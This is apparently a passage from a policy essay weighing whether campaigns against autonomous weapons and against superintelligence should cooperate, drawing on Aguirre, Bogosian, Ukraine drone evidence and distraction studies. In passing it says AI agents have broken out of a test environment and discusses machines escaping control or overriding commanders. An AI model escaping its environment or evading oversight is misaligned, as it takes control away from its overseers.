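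He argued that a weapons agreement would be practice and precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He drew seven parallels:

- Races between rivals are natural and dangerous in both fields.
- Armies will inevitably take part in developing autonomous weapons and may take part in developing AGI.
- National governments will inevitably take part in the first and probably in the second.
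- Developers in both fields are likely to keep secrets.
- Both technologies make it unclear who is responsible for a machine's decisions.
- Both may behave unpredictably and escape control.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

The most important parallel for a treaty is that both technologies can set off a race. A company that fears coming second has a reason to neglect safety. A government that fears an enemy's drones has a similar reason to field its own before it understands them. It can lose by staying out of the race, but also by joining it, if the race makes war more likely. An agreement lets each side hold back without giving the other an advantage.

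Autonomous weapons also raise the problem of control. Suppose engineers program a weapon to obey the laws of war, and a commander orders it to fire on a hospital. If the weapon can refuse, the army has built an armed machine that can override a human, but without that ability the army loses the protection that a soldier's conscience sometimes gives. People who study advanced AI face the same choice between a system that always obeys and one that acts on its own judgement.

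Machines are even harder to predict when they fight each other. An army wants to know what its own drones will do, but it also has a reason to make them less predictable so that the enemy can't anticipate them. Two opposing swarms could also react to each other faster than anyone could intervene.

Aguirre did not expect governments to invent institutions for AGI at short notice. Bodies such as the OECD, which already work on AI policy, deliberately leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. But those questions of national power would dominate a dangerous race for AGI, and weapons talks force rival armies to deal with them. Aguirre also thought weapons offered the easiest success, since most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies had a strong interest in them.

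The last of these conditions has weakened since 2020. Companies now compete for military AI contracts, and by 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues had counted at least 24 models of loitering munition, the Harpy's type of weapon, in 16 countries.

The institute's position paper also contains a more pessimistic version of the argument, that if states cannot stop a race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they could avoid a reckless race towards AGI. This pessimistic version doesn't follow from the claim that a treaty would help. Talks on weapons could fail because generals find the weapons useful, while nobody has much use for an AI they cannot control. Governments might then agree on preventing loss of control even after failing to agree on weapons.

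### Cheap drones as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre defined a weapon of mass destruction by how few people it takes to use one. An army with rifles needs more soldiers to kill more people, but one person's decision to use a nuclear weapon can kill a great many with little organisation behind it. Aguirre argued that small drones programmed to hunt people would also be weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch any number of them.

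Aguirre's cost estimate assumes that a factory could mass-produce drones for $100 each. If half of the drones kill someone, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $400 per death. Killing 100,000 people would therefore take 200,000 drones and $40 million. Aguirre thought this many drones might fit in a 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves each drone roughly the volume of a soft-drink can, so they could fit, but only tightly.

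Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon would kill 200,000 people in downtown San Francisco. Drones could kill as many for $80 million. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost per death would be about the same, not counting the billions spent on developing nuclear weapons. Drones would be much cheaper to develop and far harder to detect.

These figures were guesses about technology that did not yet exist in that form, and the result depends heavily on them. If each drone cost $1,000 and only one in 20 killed anyone, a death would cost $40,000 and the whole attack $4 billion. A large state could still afford that, but most terrorist groups could not. The estimate is therefore better evidence about what governments might do than about what terrorists might do, though warnings about these weapons often feature terrorists.

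Aguirre also expected people to be more willing to use drones than nuclear weapons. Drones would leave buildings and land intact, and an attacker could program them to spare children or to kill only soldiers. The same ability to select targets would let a government hunt one ethnic group. A more accurate weapon could thus cause fewer accidental deaths and still make deliberate massacres easier.

### The risk of a larger war

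Aguirre gave several reasons to think that autonomous weapons would make major war more likely. They would make assassinations easier to carry out and harder to trace. A government that risks no soldiers may be quicker to attack. Smaller powers could overtake larger ones by improving their software, which would unsettle a balance of power that rests on decades of military spending. He thought the worst danger was that machines would start or escalate a fight by accident.

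Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would matter because such a war would kill so many people. Aguirre used estimates of 1 to 7 billion deaths and a 0.5 to 20 per cent probability of war over the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth of its value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 140 million.

He then compared this risk with the best argument for the weapons, which is that machines can die in place of soldiers. Let N be the number of soldiers who would die in a conventional war, and M the number of people who would die if the war turned nuclear. The probability that this happens is P<sub>n</sub> if people do the fighting and P<sub>y</sub> if machines do. Expected deaths are then:

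- with human soldiers, N + P<sub>n</sub>M
- with machines, P<sub>y</sub>M

Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in expected deaths from using machines, (P<sub>y</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>)M − N. Expected deaths are equal when P<sub>y</sub> − P<sub>n</sub> = N/M. For a war that would kill 50,000 soldiers and could lead to a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people, using machines would increase expected deaths if it raised the probability of nuclear war by more than 1 in 40,000.

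| Added risk of nuclear war with machines | Added expected nuclear deaths | Soldiers spared | Net effect of using machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 fewer deaths |
| 1 in 40,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | No change |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,950,000 more deaths |

Aguirre's formula for the difference, (P<sub>y</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>)(M − N), is wrong. It gives zero if the probabilities are equal, although machines would have saved all 50,000 soldiers. For an added risk of 1 in 100,000, it gives about 20,000 extra deaths, when the correct answer is 30,000 fewer. The mistake favours his conclusion, but it matters little once the added risk is well above the break-even point.

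The calculation assumes that machines would spare every soldier and leave civilian deaths in the conventional war unchanged. More importantly, it doesn't show that machines add any risk of nuclear war, and sceptics such as Bogosian dispute that they do. But it means that someone who defends autonomous weapons because they save soldiers has to be very confident that the weapons don't add to that risk.

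### Instability without superintelligence

Simmons-Edler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about war without appealing to AGI. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even then, they argue, the weapons would make the world less stable, because leaders suffer politically when their own soldiers die, and would suffer less if machines did more of the fighting.

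A government could invade a weaker country with less opposition at home. The weaker side could not deter it by killing its soldiers, so it might turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians. Small clashes between equal powers would be easier to start, and any of them could grow into a larger war. Better engineering would not help, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers and so let the side that owns them fight with fewer losses.

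Their second concern is restrictions on research. If military power depends on AI experts, data and chips, governments will want to keep all three from their rivals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect more export controls, censorship of papers and monitoring of researchers, and they point to Chinese universities that the state has already drawn into weapons programmes. The 2015 letter also worried about damage to the field, but from an angry public, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear armies as well.

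The argument about autonomous weapons rests on only two main assumptions, that armies will replace soldiers with machines and that leaders fight more readily when fewer of their own people die. A warning about superintelligence also depends on someone building superintelligence and on the usual means of control failing. This difference has shrunk since 2024, because AI has become much more capable and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test environment. But the weapons argument would still hold if AI stopped improving now.

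The paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues supports the case for taking weapons seriously better than it supports a joint campaign. They would prefer that nobody had developed the weapons, but they think it is probably too late for a complete ban. They recommend keeping a significant number of people on the battlefield, publishing detailed reports on what the weapons do, and placing independent observers in command centres. They also advise governments not to restrict basic AI research, and they call controls on AI hardware and software futile. A ban on developing superintelligence would need roughly these kinds of restrictions and controls.

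### Fear as a political resource

The critics in the previous section hold that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from existing weapons. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that fear of extreme risks can help bring those weapons under control. They follow the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people could agree more easily on the evils a technology might bring than on the good it should achieve. In their account, fear of nuclear war built public support for arms control, and pressure from scientists, governments and health organisations led to the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

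In both examples, people feared the weapons that the treaties later limited, so the examples don't show that fear of one technology produces rules for another. Kritski and Almeida also set aside the "fantasy" of machines that decide to exterminate humanity and focus on people who use AI for extreme harm. Their argument therefore supports dramatic warnings about autonomous weapons, such as *Slaughterbots*, more directly than it supports warnings about superintelligence.

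### Cooperation since 2025

The Future Society, one of the three organisers of the Global Call, brought the subjects together at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law that met in London on 4 December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks from AI no one should accept. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their answers into seven domains:

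- large-scale manipulation and the safety of children
- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The proposals had notable support but not full consensus. One would forbid using AI systems "to select or attack human targets without meaningful human control". Unlike the example in the Global Call, this wording would cover an army that used Lavender with only a nominal human check. Participants also wanted an international ban on any AI that could launch nuclear weapons by itself.

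They found a similar loophole in two of the domains. On weapons, they noted that it would be hard to tell whether an officer had reviewed a decision or merely rubber-stamped it. On loss of control, they expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough. A way to detect superficial oversight would therefore help both campaigns, even if they never shared a treaty.

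Several participants saw the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons as the main place to pursue the military red lines, while others feared that undemocratic states would block or weaken them. The participants picked out AI summits and conferences, the G7 and the G20 as opportunities for 2026, much as the organisers of the Global Call had done. The participants did not include the CCW review conference.

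The Future of Life Institute has moved more easily between the two movements. During the UN talks of May 2025 in New York, it helped Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Costa Rica hold a reception, according to the programme from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. In February 2026, after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands, Tegmark used the language of the newer campaigns to talk about weapons. In the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), he called limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance "overwhelmingly popular red lines" and urged lawmakers to turn them into law.

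In September 2026 the institute sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded. Ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations to begin at the November conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Elders and the institute had already made a joint appeal in February 2024 about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *All Open Letters*.

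Much of this cooperation depends on one organisation. If the institute changed its priorities, far fewer people would regularly attend both sets of meetings. Shared events are also weaker evidence of an alliance than a shared strategy would be.

The Future of Life Institute now agrees on strategy with at least one founder of the weapons campaign, Human Rights Watch, which told the UN in 2024 that the CCW had "run its course". The institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), published the day the Geneva conference ended, is subtitled "We must take the issue elsewhere".

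## The case for keeping the campaigns apart

The Future of Life Institute works on both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, but some people who worry about advanced AI think it should not work on weapons. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, made this argument to effective altruists. He first made it after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the UN for a ban in August 2017, and he disclosed that he had just started on a research proposal for the US Army. *On AI weapons* (2019), which he published under the name kbog, reviews the costs and benefits at greater length. When Aguirre argued for a common cause a year later, Bogosian objected in the comments and Aguirre replied.

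Little has been written on this side of the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page, *Autonomous weapon*, lists seven posts, two of them Bogosian's. He claimed less than the title of his first post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, suggests. By 2019 he thought the weapons were more likely to do good than harm, but he was unsure and considered neutrality defensible. He was more confident that nobody should spend effort opposing them.

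### Soldiers, civilians and machines

Weapons campaigners often object that a machine cannot weigh the moral significance of killing. Bogosian replies that soldiers rarely do either. In his account of an artillery strike, an officer tells an observer to request fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and a gun crew shoots. None of them stops to consider whether the killing is right. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad. Bogosian sees no reason why an army could not assign blame for a machine's mistake in the same way.

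This argument is a good reply to anyone who imagines that a soldier deliberates before each shot. It is less effective against the demand for meaningful human control, because several people in the artillery unit know what they are firing at and can stop. A weapon that chooses its target after launch removes those checks.

Bogosian's main argument is that machines could die in place of soldiers. Critics such as Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that governments would then fight more wars. Bogosian calculated how many more wars it would take to cancel the benefit. If half the people killed in a war are civilians, fully automated armies would halve the deaths, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose. If three quarters are civilians, total deaths would rise once wars became just over a third more frequent. The civilian share in the wars he surveyed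 ranged from 0.3 per cent in the Falklands to between 73 and 84 per cent in Kosovo, so the increase needed depends heavily on the type of war.

He added that body armour and remote-controlled vehicles also protect soldiers, and nobody wants to ban those. But if remote control saves the same soldiers, a ban on autonomous targeting would lead to fewer deaths than he suggests. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) describes an operation without infantry or Ukrainian casualties, and notes that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of the year.

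But the enemy can jam the signals of remotely controlled drones, and their operators have become prime targets, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The aviation expert Konstantin Kryvolap told Komersant Ukrainian that giving AI authority over the use of force would make little sense in peacetime but lets Ukraine strike despite jamming in war. Autonomy would therefore save some lives that remote control cannot, mostly those of drone pilots and the troops they support.

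Bogosian's example of accident risk was the Phalanx gun, which had accidentally killed two people. He estimated that manual guns on four American ships that had fatal incidents would have needed 36 more sailors, about 2.5 of whom would have died. A difference of half a death is too small to prove which kind of gun is safer, and the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would probably leave the Phalanx legal anyway.

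He also expected armies to reject any weapon that could not tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones, and thought that a machine with this ability could also recognise civilian clothes. That ability protects civilians only if the army wants to spare them. The operators of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had sent it to look for propane tanks at a petrol station.

### Lives saved and the risk of nuclear war

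In his exchange with Aguirre, Bogosian calculated that if automation cut deaths in conflicts involving states by a quarter, from about 87,000 a year, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades.

Bogosian then conceded that a larger risk of nuclear war could outweigh this benefit. He took rough midpoints of Aguirre's ranges, 4 billion deaths and a 10 per cent chance of war, which give 400 million expected deaths. Raising the probability by a tenth, to 11 per cent, as Aguirre had supposed, adds 40 million expected deaths, about 60 times the number of lives Bogosian hoped automation would save. An increase from 10 to 10.02 per cent would cancel the whole benefit. Bogosian acknowledged that the nuclear risk now seemed much more important to him than some of the direct effects.

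He still thought an increase of a tenth was too pessimistic. He argued that a clash that destroys only machines should cause less anger, because one government can compensate another for lost equipment but not for dead soldiers. Aguirre replied that the weapons would be cheaper and safer to use and harder to trace, so governments would use them more often. Bogosian asked how a weapon could seem risk-free to its users and also be likely to cause a dangerous escalation.

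Both can be true. A commander may correctly judge that one deniable strike carries little risk, even though many commanders reasoning this way make a major war more likely. But neither man had evidence on how large this effect would be, or even whether machines would raise or lower the risk overall. Without that evidence, the figure of 650,000 lives is not enough to show whether the weapons do more good than harm.

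### The limits of a mass drone attack

Bogosian made more concrete objections to Aguirre's scenario of a container of cheap killer drones. A $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres. In a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, roughly 310 people would be within that range, so most of the 200,000 drones would have nobody to attack. Consumer drones that could fly one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. The estimate of $400 per death therefore combines the price of the short-range drone with the range of the more expensive ones.

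People would also have time to react. Bogosian guessed that a drone flying among buildings would average 20 kilometres an hour and take half an hour to reach people 10 kilometres away. The first explosions would alert everyone else, and people would spread the warning by phone. If the drones waited until all were in position, people would notice them gathering. An attacker could release them from several places, but this would be hard to coordinate. Most people would be in buildings or vehicles, and the drones would soon run out of power. Cities that expected attacks could cover pavements or install devices to shoot drones down.

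He concluded that only a state could produce hundreds of thousands of such machines, and he dismissed the idea that an army would build them and then lose them to terrorists.

Aguirre called this highly speculative. He said Bogosian considered only drones and assumed that attackers would improve little while defenders protected every vulnerable place. Even if the defences worked, he argued, they would be expensive and people would live in fear. Aguirre agreed that smaller states were a much greater danger than terrorist groups acting alone, but pointed out that manufacturers export weapons and that states pass them on, as Syria had to Hezbollah. Bogosian answered that defences would improve too, and asked what other autonomous weapons Aguirre had in mind.

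Later evidence supports each of them on a different point. The Nvidia computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars, according to Kramer, which is more than Aguirre allowed for an entire drone. If a complete drone cost $1,000 and Aguirre's other assumptions held, an attack would cost $4,000 per death, or $400 million to kill 100,000 people, which many states but few terrorist groups could pay.

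But Bogosian had also expected armies to tie their targeting software to specialised military hardware, which would keep it from terrorists. The Russian drones used a widely resold consumer product, and Ukrainian investigators could read the code because it was unencrypted. This evidence doesn't undermine his second argument, that a ban applying to armies would do little to stop terrorists because they could adapt civilian technology themselves.

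### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Bogosian also noted that three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like those in the film, which suggested to him that they were neither easy to make nor very useful. Aguirre replied that the film was a warning about what could happen, like *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war. He also cited a report by the peace organisation PAX on weapons such as the Kargu, a Turkish drone.

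For several years the war in Ukraine seemed to support Bogosian. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator, for instance to identify a target or retrain the software for new surroundings. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that Ukrainian systems did not usually find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In the swarms that The Decoder describes, a person marks the area and the drones work out which of them will strike and when.

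The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an earlier, more autonomous attack in a claim made public on 10 June 2026. He said that around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that sells such drones, so his claim needs another source.

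The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 is much better. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists what Ukrainian investigators found. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of them sending radio signals. It had a camera but no antenna for an operator to control it. It carried terrain images for navigation, and code that indicated which objects it had learned to attack. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed which model the computers were.

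The investigators work for one side in the war, and the reporters did not photograph the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. But a drone that can neither receive orders nor transmit pictures has to choose its own exact point of impact unless someone programmed the coordinates in advance, which the code for recognising propane tanks makes unlikely. Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, with no reported deaths.

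Campaigners and the UN describe this evidence differently. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) tells governments that autonomous weapons are "now being deployed to the battlefield", and gives Ukraine as its example. Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use as of 25 August. The coalition's definition covers the Zaporizhzhia drone, but the joint appeal by the UN and the Red Cross was about machines that target people, and that drone apparently did not target people.

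Some funders worried about catastrophe go further than the coalition. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* calls slaughterbots "a regular feature of Ukraine’s battlefields" and says that Ukrainian drones can kill a Russian soldier for about $1,000, close to Aguirre's $400. But people still choose the targets for most of those drones, so the figure is weak evidence of what autonomous killing costs. McAuliffe (2026) is more careful, writing in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

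Bogosian's observation no longer holds for autonomous attack drones, because both armies are testing them. It may still hold for the weapon in the film, because a palm-sized machine that hunts people in huge numbers is very different from a group of six drones aimed at fuel tanks.

### Who the stigma restrains

Much of Bogosian's criticism was about the campaigners' methods. He argued that films and open letters mostly reach engineers and voters in democracies, so they weaken the countries he would like to be strong. He cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and a threat by 57 scientists to boycott a South Korean university that did military research. If Russia and China saw Western researchers refusing to work on weapons, they would have less reason to accept limits of their own.

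Aguirre found this strange, because a government must see a weapon as a problem and be willing to give it up before it can agree with others to do so. Bogosian accepted much of this reply. He said he had been thinking of campaigners who tell people, before any agreement exists, not to build the weapons, and that a treaty could be worthwhile even where giving up a weapon unilaterally would be harmful. In his 2019 post he had already advised opponents of the weapons to work directly for a treaty, which is what Stop Killer Robots does in Geneva.

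By late 2026 there was some evidence that stigma restrains Western companies. Anthropic, for example, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons. The American government was much less restrained. It set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in April, according to Founders Pledge, and JURIST named the United States alongside Russia as an opponent of the treaty mandate in November. Ukraine, a democracy under invasion, is testing the weapons too. Bogosian was right that public disapproval falls unevenly, but so far it seems to have deprived democracies of a few suppliers and not of the weapons themselves.

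Bogosian wanted critics to focus on another danger, that a ruler could use autonomous weapons against his own people. In Sudan and Armenia in 2018, and in Bolivia in 2019, soldiers or police helped bring down leaders by turning against them, which obedient machines would not do. He proposed requiring autonomous weapons to refuse to target their own country's people. This red line on behaviour would require a machine that disobeys its commander, the same problem that Aguirre saw in both weapons and advanced AI.

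Bogosian also conceded that an arms race would probably increase the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. As compensation, he hoped that armies would set strict standards for machines that kill and that civilian developers could learn from them. Khlaaf and Myers West's account of Task Force Lima suggests that the Pentagon has sometimes instead borrowed the AI industry's looser tests.

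### Why humanitarian campaigners might keep their distance

There is little evidence of a matching objection from the weapons campaign, and most of it is indirect. In its August briefing, Stop Killer Robots based its case for negotiations on human control, international law and the protection of civilians, and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. It also warned that the talks had become so focused on legal compliance that governments might neglect the wider importance of human control. The coalition's case therefore goes beyond the laws of war, but it is still only about weapons.

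One plausible reason for keeping the campaigns apart is legal. A court that investigates an unlawful attack needs to know who decided what, and autonomous targeting already makes this hard to reconstruct, according to Small Wars Journal. Talk of machines with aims of their own could make it easier for a commander to blame the machine.

The briefing also suggests a practical reason for keeping the campaigns apart, although Stop Killer Robots does not present it as one. If the November conference could not agree on a mandate, a state could propose a protocol under Article 8 of the CCW. The Secretary-General would then ask every party for its view, and a negotiating conference would follow if a majority, at least 65, agreed. At the time, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and some of them might not have supported this procedure. Losing even a few governments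 over a second demand about superintelligence could therefore have left the coalition short of a majority.

Distrust of AI companies is easier to document, and the June 2026 statement on AI in warfare is one example. A company that supplies armies would be an awkward partner for the groups behind that statement. The objection applies less to the Global Call, which no AI company organised.

Humanitarian organisations welcome the authority of people who build AI, at least when those people are arguing for limits on weapons. Fortune reports that the UN and the Red Cross, in their August appeal, cited the alarm of scientists and engineers who develop these systems as a reason for states to act. The coalition had already hosted the event at which the Future of Life Institute launched *Slaughterbots*.

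### Separate campaigns and separate treaties

Most of Bogosian's arguments are about whether autonomous weapons are harmful, not whether the two campaigns should work together. If he is right that the weapons save lives, Stop Killer Robots should drop its treaty with or without allies, and if he is wrong, his estimates of deaths and drone ranges are no reason to keep the campaigns apart. His argument that effort is better spent elsewhere is relevant to an alliance. So is the concern, raised by a commenter on *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk*, that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill needed for other AI rules.

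The best reason to keep the campaigns apart, which even opponents of autonomous weapons can accept, is that a government may support one ban but not the other. A government under invasion might accept a ban on superintelligence but refuse to give up drones that can fly through jamming. Another might want to ban those drones but doubt that superintelligence is possible. A treaty covering both would lose both governments, but with separate treaties, each could sign the one it supports. Campaigners can still share staff, evidence and meetings, as the Future of Life Institute does.

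## Did worry about catastrophe draw attention from autonomous weapons?

Critics who say that fear of a future catastrophe pushed autonomous weapons aside need to show that this fear reduced attention to weapons, not just that people talk more about extinction. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles on AI weapons and 20 on extinction in one year, then 100 and 300 the next. Weapons would have become the smaller subject without losing any coverage. If editors had cut the weapons articles to 60 to make room, extinction would have displaced weapons. Displacement can happen even while coverage grows, if weapons articles rose to 120 but would have reached 150 without the extinction coverage.

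"Attention" also covers several things that need separate evidence.

| What worry about catastrophe might displace | What to expect if it did |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about present harms |
| Media coverage | Articles on AI weapons become rarer, or grow more slowly, when extinction is in the news |
| Money | Donors move grants from weapons work to AI safety, or reject weapons proposals to pay for it |
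| Diplomatic time | Governments meet less often about weapons, send fewer delegations or withdraw their support |

### Public concern

Only the first of these has had a direct experimental test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

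Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

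The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was statistically uncertain. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

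One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that a few results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third experiment the same rating rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every outcome instead of one from each category. But it included no Britons, so it can't rule out that they reacted differently.

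The article's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Participants could also give both extinction and job losses a ten, whereas newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. They answered after reading a few headlines, while critics are worried about how years of coverage affect people in power. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

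The article doesn't mention weapons either. Its examples of present harms include bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. Most Americans are more likely to lose a job to AI than to encounter an armed drone, so their concern about weapons might be weaker and easier to displace. But stories about machines wiping out humanity could remind readers of killer robots more than stories about biased hiring software would. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

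The third experiment partly replicated the first two, but no other team appears to have repeated the test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey with a similar design, tracked the opinions of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, but it covered existential risk and not present harms.

Other surveys suggest that extinction is a weak competitor for public concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Specialists still worry about weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three AI risks that worried them most for the next five years, and 26.8 per cent chose "Weapons & cyberattacks", the highest share for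 any of the 24 options. The category is too broad to show how many of them were thinking of autonomous weapons.

Some critics who feared that worry about catastrophe would distract from other problems with AI have changed their minds, including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes him as saying that the fear has proved unfounded, both for individuals' opinions and for the work of the coalitions that influence policy. He argues that since the American executive order of 2023, people who work on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, although they generally don't want to work together. That is a good argument about bias or privacy, which the order covered, but it is less convincing about military AI because,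 as Khlaaf and colleagues pointed out, the order's main safety threshold would have missed most targeting software.

### Grunewald's review

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, noticed that people were asserting or denying the distraction claim without checking it. He disclosed that he was closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants, and whether concern about climate change had displaced older environmental causes. He thought each kind of evidence was weak on its own, but that together they gave some reason to doubt the claim.

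The policies were mostly evidence against the idea that worry about catastrophe drew attention from present harms. The executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and elections. Advocates who focused on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 as before.

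The British summit at Bletchley Park was an exception. Three of its four round tables on risk were on subjects related to extinction, and Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that extinction had crowded out other concerns. He argued that an international summit should focus on global dangers and leave local ones to national governments. This is a reasonable reply to people who wanted more time for biased algorithms, but not to weapons campaigners, whose subject is also international. The better reply is that military AI would probably have been off the agenda anyway because China attended.

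His search data are more useful here because they include the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons". Searches for it fell by half a standard deviation from the months before the extinction warnings to the months after. If searches follow a bell curve, this is like going from an average week to a week with fewer searches than about 70 per cent of weeks. Grunewald nevertheless listed autonomous weapons among the present harms that had attracted growing interest since spring. Interest may have dropped and then partly recovered, but the drop is what critics would expect.

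To test whether talk of extinction had caused such changes, he estimated how searches for each topic moved with searches for existential risk, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for autonomous weapons rose by 0.1, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.30. The data are therefore consistent with a small fall, no effect or a modest rise. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, while searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3.

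These estimates assume that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search. A popular film about murderous robots could break that assumption by leading people to look up both weapons and extinction. Grunewald acknowledged that the model was probably wrong in this way. The search phrase is also diplomatic jargon, and many people would type "killer robots" instead. His review ended months before the reports about Lavender and nearly two years before the Global Call, so it cannot measure the effect of the newer campaigns.

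### News coverage

Critics still blame AI companies for the way people talk about risk. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* accuses executives of directing attention to potential threats instead of present harm. It points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in 2023 kept to one. This is a fair reason to doubt their sincerity, but it doesn't show that journalists followed their lead.

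The largest relevant count suggests that most news articles about harm from AI did not discuss existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to find 16,312 articles describing harm from AI in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About half discussed harm to society, such as lost jobs or political deception, a third discussed legal matters such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.2 per cent discussed existential risk.

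The researchers also sorted a random sample of 1,060 harms by hand, which gives a rough idea of how much coverage weapons received.

| Type of harm | Number in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 140 | 13.2% |
| Deception and manipulation | 100 | 9.4% |
| Privacy | 72 | 6.8% |
| Existential risk | 38 | 3.6% |
| Violence and extremism, including AI in warfare | 12 | 1.1% |

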